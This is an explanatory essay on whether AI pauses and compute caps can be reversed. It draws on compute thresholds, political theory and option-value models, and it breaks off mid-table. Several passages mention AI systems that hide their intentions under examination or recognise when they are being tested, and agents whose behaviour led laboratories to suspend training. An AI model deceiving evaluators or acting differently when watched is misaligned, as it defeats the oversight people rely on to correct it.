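# Can Pauses and Compute Caps on Frontier AI Be Reversed?

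## What pauses and compute caps are, and what it means to reverse one

A pause on frontier AI is a temporary stop to building AI systems more capable than those that already exist. A compute cap is an upper limit on the computing power a developer may use, usually to train a single system. Since 2023, campaigners, researchers and some politicians have argued for one or the other, mostly to gain time for safety research, for new regulators to start work, or for governments to reach agreement. They usually present the measure as temporary, but critics doubt that it would be.

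Suppose a government pauses the largest training runs for one year. The pause might end automatically when the law lapses, or the law might require a vote, a regulator's finding that the next systems will be safe, or the consent of other governments that paused at the same time. Ending the pause would not by itself undo what changed during the year. Chipmakers will have made more and faster chips, and researchers will have found ways to get more out of each one. A rival country that never paused may have caught up, and a new inspectorate will have staff, a budget and legal powers that nobody held a year earlier.

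### The terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building their successors. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reported that OpenAI, Meta and regulators typically used the phrase to distinguish the largest and potentially riskiest models from less capable technology. The frontier moves, so a rule that names a particular model as the limit soon becomes outdated.

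To train a model, a developer passes a very large amount of data through a network and adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, until the output improves. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a user's question. Most pause proposals would stop some training but allow inference, so people could keep using the tools they already have.

Developers measure a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it performs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from FLOPS, with a capital S, which means operations per second and measures the speed of a chip or cluster. Drafters of rules have used both.

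A ban, unlike a pause, has no planned end. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a ban in a bill that would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Slowing down differs from both. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines "pacing the frontier" as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level appear in a given jurisdiction. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants the law to require a slower pace but calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

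"Moratorium" is the usual word for a pause imposed by a public authority or a treaty. American readers may know the phrase "AI moratorium" from a 2025 proposal for a ten-year freeze on state AI laws, which would have restricted regulators rather than AI laboratories. The Senate struck the freeze from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Congress is still debating how far federal law should override state law, but that debate is not about stopping AI development.

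### How much computing is 10²⁵ operations?

Under the European Union's AI Act, as Technology's Legal Edge (2025) explains, regulators presume that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer may contest the presumption. In the United States, the FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, would cover only developers who train models above 10²⁶ operations, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. Both measures let developers exceed the threshold but attach duties to doing so, such as reporting serious incidents in the European case. A compute cap would prohibit training above the threshold.

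To see what such a wall would stop, one needs to convert operations into chips and days. The European Commission (2025) gives developers a formula for this in its guidelines on the Act:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip, and U the share of that peak which the chips achieve in practice. For the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, the Commission takes a peak of 989 trillion operations a second. If a developer gets 40% of that, each chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Then:

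- 10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds;
- dividing by the 86,400 seconds in a day gives about 289,000 chip-days;
- 10,000 such chips therefore need about 29 days.

The same sum for other clusters, if the bigger ones lose no efficiency, comes out like this:

| Chips | Days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 289 | 2,894 |
| 10,000 | 29 | 289 |
| 100,000 | 3 | 29 |

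The 29-day figure is a rough estimate. At 50% of peak, the share the Commission assumes in its worked examples, it falls to 23 days. The Commission also allows developers' estimates to be off by up to 30% in either direction, so a run that a company honestly reports at 0.8 × 10²⁵ could actually be slightly above the threshold.

A second method estimates the total from the design of the model. For many large language models, the total is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the fragments of text on which the model trains. For a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens, that is about 10²⁵. An inspector who has both the chip records and the design can check one estimate against the other.

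### Where a limit can fall

Those 10,000 chips could finish twelve runs of 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. A cap on the size of a single run would allow all twelve if each stayed just below the limit, so it does little to restrict a company's total computing.

The gap matters because much of a laboratory's computing goes into experiments. When the Commission adds up a model's training compute, it leaves out exploratory research that helps only "through lessons learnt by humans", along with failed experiments in making synthetic data and tests of the finished model. That is sensible for classifying a model, but it leaves a large loophole if the aim is to hold capability still, since a company could spend the year under a cap learning how to get more from each permitted run. Similarly, when Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining (the first and most expensive stage of training) in late 2026,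 smaller-scale research continued, and UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei expected this research to make up part of the delay.

A limit on research computing would have to count all computation. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe one way to do this, called offline licensing, in which each chip receives a budget of operations and then stops, or slows severely, until an authority issues a new licence. The count alone doesn't show whether a chip was used for a dangerous experiment or a safety test. Somebody has to decide which research gets the next licence, and this gives them much more power than a cap on single runs requires.

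Governments could also limit the chips. Some proposals that Al Ramiah and colleagues cite set a threshold of 10²⁰ FLOPS per cluster, which is about 101,000 H100s at peak speed. At 40% of peak, a cluster of that size performs 10²⁵ FLOP in under three days. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed going further, as two of them told Nautilus in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. For perhaps ten years, they would halt production of chips capable of training new frontier models, while factories made "inference-only" chips that run existing models.

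The bluntest limit is on building data centres. American voters passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres in November 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), and the firm expects data centre legislation in Congress to deal largely with energy, water and electricity bills. A limit on construction doesn't restrict existing centres, whose owners can still train any model there.

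These limits also end differently. When a government lifts a cap on training runs, developers can resume work at once with a year's accumulated hardware. That makes the cap the quickest limit to lift, but it probably also carries the greatest danger of a sudden jump. A long halt in chip production prevents the jump because it leaves no such stockpile, but it takes longest to undo because manufacturers would need time to rebuild output.

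### Four senses of "reversible"

People who argue about whether a pause is reversible often mean different things by "reversible". Suppose a town closes its high street to cars for a year. The order expires on schedule and workmen remove the barriers in a morning, so the closure is fully reversible in law and in engineering. But it is not reversible for the shopkeepers, because shoppers have got used to the retail park outside town and do not come back. The traffic wardens hired for the closure, whose wages come out of the fines, have moved on to other streets, leaving the town with an enforcement office it never meant to keep.

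A measure is legally reversible if a known authority can end it by a known procedure. Of the four kinds of reversibility, this is the easiest to write into the measure's text, and an expiry date is enough to provide it.

Technical reversibility means that development can resume roughly where it stopped, without a dangerous jump or a long restart. The usual worry is compute overhang, computing power that builds up while its use is restricted and that companies can apply all at once when the restriction ends. *Pause For Thought*, Astral Codex Ten's review of a September 2023 online debate on pausing AI, explains the reasoning. A pause might slow the discovery of better methods a little, but hardware would keep improving. When the pause ended, every company would rush to use the accumulated gains, and AI would advance in one leap when it might otherwise have advanced in steps that people could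 test and correct. The argument assumes that chip production continues, so it applies much less to a pause that also halts chip production.

A measure is institutionally reversible if the agencies, powers and interests it creates can be undone. In the debate, Matthew Barnett pointed to supposedly temporary moratoria that became permanent, and to regulators so strict that the activity they oversaw all but ceased. David Manheim was not convinced that a policy would stay in place indefinitely once everyone agreed it no longer served a purpose. His reply assumes that everyone would agree, but an agency's staff and any companies that the restrictions shelter from competition have reasons not to.

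Strategic reversibility is whether companies and states can regain the positions they held relative to each other before a pause. If the United States pauses and China does not, the United States resumes where it left off after China has caught up, and an expiry clause does not restore the lost lead. The same holds between companies, and Astral Codex Ten adds that those most worried about safety are the most likely to comply. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the resulting dilemma, in which everybody may be safer if all slow down together, but whoever slows down alone risks losing.

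Declining to pause can also be irreversible. Al Ramiah and colleagues want a pause mechanism because they fear a permanent loss of human control over AI, after which nobody could correct the mistake. Publishing a model's parameters is a milder example, because copies spread and nobody can recall them.

But a pause that became permanent could also do lasting damage. The Astral Codex Ten review puts the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, and the chance of catastrophe or social collapse within a century *without* AI at over 50%. These are one writer's guesses, and he still thinks short, carefully designed pauses could help a great deal. They do show why the argument that "we can always lift it later" does little to settle whether to pause. Pausing and continuing both risk an error that nobody can repair, so any comparison has to weigh how likely each error is and whether people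 would notice it in time.

### What a moratorium has to specify

Manheim complained during the 2023 debate that people were taking sides on a policy with no details. He asked what a moratorium includes, when and how it would work, and what concrete steps would lead to it. To answer these questions, anyone drafting a real text would have to decide at least which activity stops, who must stop, what triggers the stop, and what ends it.

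Manheim thought there was more agreement about which activities a pause would cover than the quarrel suggested. Existing systems would stay in use, and academic work on current models would continue, as would safety research that did not itself involve building something dangerous. He wanted standards to sort future models into those that nobody may build, those that need approval, and those that developers may release freely. The boundary between permitted and prohibited work is hard to draw, and it has become harder now that AI systems help to build their successors. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether a pause on AI self-improvement would forbid using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline, or an agent that runs experiments and picks the best results. Without a clear definition, he is not sure what a ban would prohibit. A rule that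 vague is also hard to lift, because nobody can say exactly what becomes lawful again.

Manheim argued that a halt by a single company or country would not be credible and would favour the least responsible developers. He envisioned an agreement among countries and international corporations. This would make the start of a pause fairer but complicate its end, because the parties would have to agree on when to resume.

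The trigger can be a date, a threshold or an event. Manheim proposed that every country pass a law under which, from 2025, nobody could train or deploy a system larger than GPT-4 unless an international body had reviewed it. Others preferred to wait until just before AI became dangerous, then pause for slightly less time than the leader is ahead of its rivals. A leader two years ahead could pause for almost two years. This plan depends on knowing how close the danger is and how large the lead is, and its supporters concede that nobody may know either.

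Most proposals give the least detail on how a pause or cap would end. Manheim wanted each prohibition to last indefinitely, with experts inside the governing body relaxing it for one type of system at a time as they came to agree that the type was safe. Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause, predicted that the debate over lifting it would become a culture war almost unconnected with the state of safety research. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which appears on the website of the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), shows how this difficulty arises. Its signatories want a prohibition that lasts until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support, but the statement names nobody to declare that these conditions have been met.

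### The pause letter of March 2023

The best-known request for a pause came from the same institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology. In an open letter of 22 March 2023, it called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 that month. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors. If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, the institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit.

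The letter settled two of the four decisions, namely who must stop and when. It gave no measure of "more powerful", and "at least six months" set a minimum length but no maximum and no test for ending the pause. Fortune (2023) pointed out that the letter did not explain how anyone would verify the pause.

*The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024) reported that more than 30,000 people had signed the letter within a year, but the laboratories did not stop. Six months after it was published, Axios found the work "still charging ahead", and Gizmodo (2023) reported that OpenAI was continuing work on newer models while Meta and Amazon moved resources into the race. Public debate did shift. The White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from technology companies, and Britain called an international summit on frontier AI. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director and the letter's organiser,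 was by then speaking of "slowing down" AI development.

Even a pause that everybody obeyed might have changed little. According to Astral Codex Ten, most people in the September debate expected the companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, and the organisers could find nobody to defend the letter's version of a pause. No laboratory paused, so the episode provides no evidence about how a pause ends. Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic did each suspend some training for a few weeks in 2026, though they did so because of the behaviour of their own AI agents.

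## Political theory: gradual reform or a change of institutions

People who want a pause often compare it to grounding a type of aircraft after a crash, an interruption that leaves everything else as it was. Their critics see it as a change in how a society governs research and industry. Long before anyone proposed pausing AI, political theorists had already argued about which reforms a society can try and then undo, and which change it so much that it cannot easily go back.

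### Popper's two kinds of reform

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known answer in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1944) and *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He distinguished two kinds of "social engineering", his term for deliberate reform. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, piecemeal engineers change one institution at a time to address a specific problem, such as unemployment, and adjust the change as they see its effects. Utopian engineers try to remodel the whole of society to fit a blueprint.

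Popper's examples of piecemeal reform included health and unemployment insurance. If a government introduces unemployment insurance and the payments run out before most recipients find work, officials can trace the hardship to the length of the payments, because they have changed little else. Voters know which ministers to blame, and parliament can lengthen the payments in the next budget.

Suppose a government merges all the farms, moves half the workforce to new towns and abolishes market prices, all under a single plan. If bread then runs short, nobody can tell which change caused it, and each ministry can blame the others. Popper expected planners in this position to improvise, which he called "unplanned planning". They also need a great deal of power to carry out the plan, and governments with that much power tend to silence critics, so the planners don't hear the complaints they need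 to find out what is going wrong.

A large reform is not necessarily utopian. Popper allowed the piecemeal reformer to keep an open mind about how far a reform should go, but objected to deciding beforehand that everything must be rebuilt. A reform's goal doesn't determine whether it is utopian either. Bailly, in *Karl Popper's The Open Society and its Enemies, Chapters 1-3*, quotes Popper's description of a science that would tell a government how to avoid a depression or how to produce one.

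Charles Lindblom, an American political scientist, came to a similar view by thinking about how officials make decisions. In "The Science of 'Muddling Through'" (1959) he described an administrator who has to set policy on inflation. In practice, officials compare a few options that differ slightly from existing policy. Nobody has the time or knowledge to follow the theoretical method, which is to list every value at stake and every possible policy, then work out the consequences of each.

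Lindblom also thought this method was often the wiser one. Small steps resemble earlier steps, so their results are easier to predict, and officials can reverse a bad step fairly quickly. People with different aims can also agree on a step without agreeing on the reason for it. A senator who fears extinction and a union leader who fears unemployment could both support a two-month delay on new models.

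Yehezkel Dror, an Israeli political scientist, replied in 1964 that muddling through works only where present policy is broadly satisfactory and neither the problem nor the means of dealing with it changes quickly. Frontier AI changes very quickly. Lindblom answered in 1979 that a rapid series of small changes can transform a policy sooner than a rare large one, but this helps only if legislatures can act that often. Some reforms can't be made in stages. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967, all vehicles had to switch at the same time.

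### Why a lasting halt may not be piecemeal

A six-month pause on the largest training runs, with a fixed end, looks piecemeal because it stops one activity at a few companies. In the 2023 debate, Matthew Barnett argued that an indefinite pause is a different kind of measure, and that a brief pause could become indefinite. He was unsure whether a brief pause would do good or harm, but thought an indefinite one would probably do harm. By "indefinite" he meant restrictions with no fixed end date that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years. He put the chance of such restrictions at between 10% and 50%, a personal estimate not based on any calculation.

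Governments might write an indefinite pause into law from the start. Barnett also expected them to keep extending a short pause by default if companies had to prove their systems safe before it could end. Many people who worry about AI fear that a system will hide its intentions even under close examination. Barnett doubted that anyone could prove a system safe, even within decades, if they are right. Officials who feared a compute overhang would have another reason to extend the pause.

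Pausing only until a regulator is ready, an idea Astral Codex Ten discusses, would offer a clearer exit, but the regulator might then keep refusing permission. In that account, defenders of regulation say that it fails in a predictable direction, since it usually prevents bad things but also prevents good ones. The example is American nuclear power, whose record is weaker evidence for strict regulation than it appears. There was supposedly no major accident after Congress's new regulator began work in 1975, but a reactor at Three Mile Island partially melted down in 1979.

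Keeping an indefinite pause in force would be harder than starting it. Barnett compared the task to closing tax havens. Governments have a strong shared interest in a minimum tax on capital, yet havens persist because each one profits from offering lower taxes. A country that broke an AI pause might gain far more. He concluded that a long pause would probably need a world government, and perhaps war against countries that refused to join.

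Falling costs make the task harder every year. Barnett estimated that developers could eventually train a human-level system with about 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the European threshold, which would have cost roughly $1 million in 2023. The figure comes from an estimate of how much the human brain computes, not from any trained system. His argument about the trend depends less on that figure. If a ban made chips ten times as expensive but the price of computing kept halving every two to three years, computing would return to its pre-ban price in about seven to ten years.

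Better methods also lower the cost, and small teams can discover and publish them. Governments would have to control what researchers write and share to stop that. Barnett therefore thought it plausible that nobody could sustain a pause for more than a few decades without a global police state, though he called this conclusion uncertain.

He took his idea of such a state from "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white or grey, meaning beneficial or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. One of his examples was a nuclear weapon that anyone could make from ordinary materials. If millions of people could each destroy a city, a few of them would, and punishing them afterwards would not save the victims.

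Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued invention will eventually make devastation of this kind extremely likely unless the world acquires much stronger preventive policing and global governance. To show how far policing might go, he described, but didn't recommend, a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones that everyone would have to wear while officers watched for suspicious behaviour. He thought it unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis was false, but warned that merely building a system for total surveillance creates a risk that somebody will use it.

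A halt needs more policing when the dangerous training is cheaper. If a frontier run takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, inspectors need to watch only large data centres. As training gets cheaper, smaller companies can do it on smaller clusters, and inspectors have to monitor those too. A halt that ends within a few years can therefore stay narrow, but one that lasts for decades has to cover more companies and smaller clusters to keep its original effect.

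A halt that limits research would also weaken open criticism, which Popper relied on to find mistakes and considered essential to progress. He investigated what scientific progress depends on by imagining how someone could stop it. Critical Rationalism's *Popper's Institutional Turn* (2017) quotes his answer, which begins with closing or controlling laboratories, periodicals and conferences. Limits on AI research would use some of these means in one field, though they wouldn't amount to a closed society.

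Market economies usually let people pursue an invention without first showing that it will do good. A drug company needs approval to sell a medicine, but its chemists generally don't need approval to look for one. Gladish's *The Society Most Conducive to Problem Solving* takes its theme from the writer Bryan Magee, who said that Popper wanted societies in which people can propose rival solutions, criticise them and really change course. A cap on large training runs leaves most of that freedom intact. If researchers needed a permit for each experiment, open-ended innovation would no longer be the norm in AI. The area affected might be very large if AI becomes a general tool for discovery.

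Popper also argued that nobody can predict future knowledge, because anyone who predicted it would already have it. So nobody can list the discoveries a halt would forgo, or say when researchers will make the safety discovery that would allow the halt to end.

Critics of Barnett's warning about a police state made the good point that people and governments would almost certainly abandon a pause before accepting totalitarian rule to preserve it. If so, his reasoning shows that an indefinite pause would collapse, and the first to break it would gain an advantage. Barnett acknowledged that his argument might count against the feasibility of a pause rather than its consequences.

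### The dispute over the baseline

All of this treats the halt as the intervention and continued development as normal. Anthony Aguirre, who organised the 2023 pause letter, rejects that starting point. *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2024) describes a race already under way, in which each generation of AI helps to build the next and nobody has a reason to slow down. A deployed system is very hard to withdraw, and even an undeployed one creates pressure to use it and a temptation to steal it.

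If Aguirre is right, developers are running an experiment on the whole of society, and it does badly by Popper's standards. There is no society without AI to compare with. Effects on jobs, elections and warfare would arrive together, making their causes hard to separate, and voters cannot dismiss the people who run the laboratories. Unlike Popper's utopians, developers have no blueprint for society, but that doesn't make the result easier to correct.

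The computer scientist David Krueger helped to set up Britain's AI Safety Institute and now campaigns against the race to build superintelligence. In an interview with Mattila in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab*, he explains how small decisions could add up to a change nobody chose. He describes the pressure on companies to use AI as "adopt or die". A company that keeps human managers loses business to one that lets AI decide, until the richest companies are those whose owners make the fewest decisions. Each adoption looks like the small steps Lindblom recommended, but a single company could reverse it only by falling behind.

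Mattila, who is sceptical of both doomsday scenarios and government power, replies that when basic freedoms are at stake, the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to intervene. He says nobody has shown him how software would end humanity, whereas people can see how a nuclear weapon destroys a city. He also doubts that AI would spread everywhere, given how many places have resisted earlier technologies. Krueger answers that those who refuse AI will become weak and easy targets for those who use it, but he admits that the path to extinction is hard to predict in detail.

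Krueger and Barnett judge safety testing similarly but disagree about what to do. Krueger thinks present tests give false assurance, partly because models may recognise when they are being tested, and concludes that further development is reckless. Barnett doubts that anyone could prove a system safe, and concludes that a pause would never end if lifting it required such proof. Both inferences are sound as far as they go, since poor tests make it harder to build AI safely and to end a pause.

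Some of the evidence weighs against restriction. People have used increasingly capable systems for years and found many faults in them. OpenAI and Anthropic made a piecemeal correction in 2026 when they suspended some training because of how their agents had behaved. This method works as long as people can still correct serious failures when they occur. If the first serious failure could be impossible to correct, Popper's own reasons for caution would favour stopping earlier. Neither his distinction nor calling one option the status quo settles which of these is true of AI.

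Popper's ethics gives no clear answer. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that politics should reduce suffering before it tries to increase happiness, and that nobody may use one generation's misery as a means to a later generation's happiness. This counts against putting people now alive at risk for the sake of future abundance. But it also counts against a very long pause that leaves sick people without cures that AI might have found. Barnett made this point in response to Bostrom's earlier argument that reducing existential risk by one percentage point could justify a delay of more than ten million years. He objected that such reasoning treats people now alive as replaceable.

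Some supporters of restriction don't promise that it will be temporary. Aguirre wants an "indefinite hard limit" on the computing used to train any one network, and a limit on how fast the network runs. His answer on when to build superhuman general-purpose AI is "Not now, perhaps not ever". He thinks society would lose little, because people have barely begun to use the systems they have, and narrow systems can do much of the rest. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundred-thousandth of the computing used for GPT-4. If it later proves safe to go further, he says, almost everyone will still be able to benefit. But people who are old or seriously ill now might not live that long.

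Aguirre's cap would be legally reversible. An international agency could raise it given something like a guarantee of provable safety, or lower it as methods improve. In either case, he wants the agency to permanently keep its power to monitor advanced AI and shut it down.

Aguirre disputes that this requires mass surveillance, because a handful of companies make the specialised chips and the agency would receive only records of how much computing the chips do. But he accepts that his system would cover ever smaller clusters over time, and that in a decade or so a single top consumer chip might reach the speed limit. Although their conclusions differ, he and Barnett agree that the controls would have to cover more hardware as technology improves, and disagree mainly over how intrusive that would become.

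### Do emergency powers outlast the emergency?

Aguirre's agency is meant to be permanent, but other pauses might also leave permanent agencies behind unintentionally. "Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics" (2000), by the political scientist Paul Pierson, explains how this can happen through path dependence, in which early choices make later alternatives harder to adopt. People pay to set up an institution, learn its rules and make plans that depend on it, and those who benefit from it gain the means to defend it. A new AI inspectorate would become harder to dismantle each year as it hired specialists and companies built their compliance departments around it, and factories might even redesign their chips to suit it.

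Pierson's earlier study of welfare cuts, *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994), offers some evidence that older programs are harder to cut. Margaret Thatcher's government cut back an earnings-related state pension that had begun only in 1978. Ronald Reagan had much less success cutting Social Security, on which Americans had relied since the 1930s. However, the two countries also differ in how easily a government can pass a law, which may explain some of the difference.

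Old institutions do sometimes end. The US Civil Aeronautics Board had controlled airline routes and fares since 1938, but Congress voted in 1978 to phase it out, over the objections of most airlines, and it closed at the end of 1984. In *Beyond Continuity* (2005), Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen argued that institutions can also change greatly in small steps while keeping their names. So a pause agency might become an ordinary safety inspectorate, or acquire duties that nobody discussed when it was set up.

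A pause also differs from a pension in who would defend it. Millions of pensioners notice a cut at once, whereas the benefits of an AI pause are spread thinly over everyone. Its direct costs fall on a few rich companies, which have strong reason to lobby for its end. A pause should therefore be easier to lift, unless the companies it shelters, or workers who think it protects their jobs, come to defend it.

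In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the American economic historian Robert Higgs argued more specifically that government grows during a war or depression and then shrinks, but not to the size it would have been without the crisis. This ratchet, as he called it, works partly through precedent. In 1932 the US government modelled the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, which lent to failing banks and railways, on a lending agency from the First World War. The following year Franklin Roosevelt closed the nation's banks under a wartime law, the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917.

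But governments do give up much of what they take on in a crisis. The US government returned the railways to their owners in 1920 after running them during the First World War. Federal spending fell from about 40% of national output in 1945 to under 12% in 1948, only a little above its pre-war share. It is also hard to separate the ratchet from governments' general tendency to grow. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and ended the twentieth century with a much larger state than the United States, so crises can't be the whole explanation. Higgs's evidence is stronger on legal powers that remain available after the officials who first used them have left office.

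For AI, that means a power to switch off computing clusters could outlast any particular cap, especially since nobody would lose money while it was not in use. Some supporters want it to last. David Manheim argued in 2023 that governments need a stop button and could not build one after the danger had appeared. This is a reasonable argument for having the power, but it also means there is little reason to expect governments to give it up when a pause ends.

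Barnett also feared that habits would persist. He noted that decades after German reunification, people in the former East were still more likely to vote for socialist politicians, and suggested that a society accustomed to surveillance might likewise remain distrustful. The comparison is loose, because the collapse of eastern industry in the 1990s may explain some of the difference in voting, and a few years of data-centre inspections would be very different from four decades of communist rule.

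### Popper's tests applied to three measures

Suppose a country makes developers wait 60 days before they use a new model to build its successor. The regulator can record which faults come to light during the wait and which appear only later. The legislature can shorten the wait if no faults appear during it over several models, or lengthen it if serious faults keep turning up in the last week. Voters know who passed the rule. If the rule is a mistake, it delays each generation by 60 days, which adds up to 360 days over six generations built one after another. But the country can repeal the rule after any generation, so the measure is close to the gradual reform Popper had in mind.

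A national cap that expires after two years is harder to judge. Other countries are a poor comparison, since they start from different positions and may speed up because of the cap. Responsibility is clear, because legislators must vote to renew the cap and voters can remove them from office. The cap can only partly be undone, because its expiry doesn't restore a lost lead or remove stockpiled computing power.

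The legislature should also say at the outset what evidence would count against renewal. Otherwise supporters can argue for renewal whatever happens, either by crediting the cap for two quiet years or by citing two alarming years as proof that the country needs it.

An indefinite global cap with limits on research allows no comparison. If 20 years pass without a catastrophe, supporters will credit the cap and opponents will say there was never any danger. The most direct test would be to train a larger system, which the cap forbids. Safety research might provide indirect evidence, but the limits would reduce that evidence too. Popper thought the main question of politics was how to stop bad rulers from doing too much damage, and his answer relied on elections. No electorate could dismiss a world authority, and a country that withdrew might face force from the others.

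The argument therefore changes when a measure restricts the research that could show it to be mistaken, or when no electorate can end it. Duration alone doesn't change the argument. An indefinite national cap might be bad policy, but a new government could repeal it. A global cap that left research below the limit free, and that lapsed unless its members renewed it, would be a very large reform, but people could still learn from it and stop. A global cap with research limits and no workable way out would be a lasting change in who may pursue knowledge and who decides, and its supporters would have to defend it as such a change, as Aguirre largely does.

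## Economic models: the value of waiting and what happens when a cap is lifted

Popper preferred reforms that a government can undo, because it can then act on what it learns. Economists have worked out the value of being able to undo a decision. In their models, a pause is worthwhile under some conditions but does more harm than good under others, depending largely on whether the pause can end.

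### Option value

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied the decision to develop a natural area, for example by flooding a valley behind a dam. A government that waits a year can still build the dam, but one that builds now cannot bring the valley back. If the government will know more next year about what the valley is worth, a planner who compares only today's average benefits will build too often, because those averages leave out the chance to act on the new information. Arrow and Fisher concluded that the planner should count the lost choice as a cost of the dam. The economist Claude Henry published the same result that year and called it the irreversibility effect.

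Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In one example, a firm can spend $1,600 on a factory that makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 today. Next year the price will move to $300 or $100, with equal probability, and stay there. At 10% interest, building today earns $600 on average after the cost of the factory. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises earns $773. The firm loses a year of sales but avoids owning a factory in a bad market, so it should wait even though building today is profitable.

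This extra value of waiting is called option value. It exists only when the act is hard to undo, waiting leaves the choice open, and information that could change the decision arrives during the delay. If the firm would build at either $100 or $300, it would gain nothing by waiting a year.

Now take a government deciding whether to allow a new AI system. In some common unit of benefit, the system is worth 100 if it turns out safe and minus 500 if it turns out disastrous, and the chance of disaster is one in ten. Going ahead yields

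0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40

on average. Waiting costs 5 and reveals which case holds. The government then goes ahead only if the system is safe, which yields 0.9 × 100 − 5 = 85.

But the pause might never end. We assume a permanent pause yields nothing, so the government loses the 5. If the chance of this is q, waiting is worth 90(1 − q) − 5, which is more than 40 only when q is below one half.

A delay that teaches nothing is worth less than going ahead even if it is certain to end. The government pays 5 and then faces the bet it faced before, for an average of 35. Most real delays would fall somewhere in between. If tests during the wait pass every safe system and catch a disastrous one half the time, the results look like this:

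| What the government does | Average result if the pause ends | Highest chance of a permanent pause at which waiting still wins |
|---|---|---|
| Goes ahead at once | 40 | – |
| Waits and learns which case holds | 85 | 50% |
| Waits and catches half of the disastrous systems | 60 | 31% |
| Waits and learns nothing | 35 | None |

So people who doubt the tests should also be less willing to risk a permanent pause. But a delay can be justified even if nobody can tell a safe system from a dangerous one. If safety research during the wait cut the chance of disaster from 10% to 5%, the value of the bet would rise to 70, or 65 after subtracting the loss from waiting.

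The answer also depends heavily on the starting risk. At a 20% chance of disaster, going ahead yields minus 20 on average, so a government that had to choose today would not build. The alternative to waiting is then never building, which yields zero, and waiting is better than that unless the chance of a permanent pause exceeds about 94%. This explains some of the disagreement between supporters and critics of a pause, because the better someone thinks the present gamble is, the more they expect to lose if a pause becomes permanent.

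Arrow and Fisher's government learns by leaving the valley alone, whereas a halt to AI stops people from learning by building and using new systems. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, in "Regulating Transformative Technologies" (2024), modelled a society that learns about a technology's harms over time. In their model, the best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. If the possible damage grows with the technology's productivity, faster productivity growth is a reason to adopt it more slowly. These results support limiting wide use while learning continues more than they support a complete halt.

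### Bostrom on how long to wait

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, estimates how long the delay should be. He considers only people alive today and asks which launch date gives them the most expected years of life. Without superintelligence, they have 40 years left on average. He assumes that a failed launch would kill everyone at once, while after a successful one medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

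If the only choices are to launch now or never, launching gives more expected years of life whenever the chance of failure is below 97%, since even a 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth 42 years, compared with about 40 without launching. The threshold depends heavily on how many years success would add. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would fall to 33%.

Bostrom then lets the risk fall as safety research proceeds. Let p₀ be the chance of catastrophe if the launch happened today, r the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, which are 1/40 and 1/1,400. The best time to launch is

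t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or immediately, if the figure in square brackets is 1 or less. In other words, people should wait until the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, that level is about 19%, whether the risk began at 50% or at 99%. Past that point, the deaths during another year of waiting cost more than the added safety is worth.

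The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give these delays, among others:

| Yearly reduction in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
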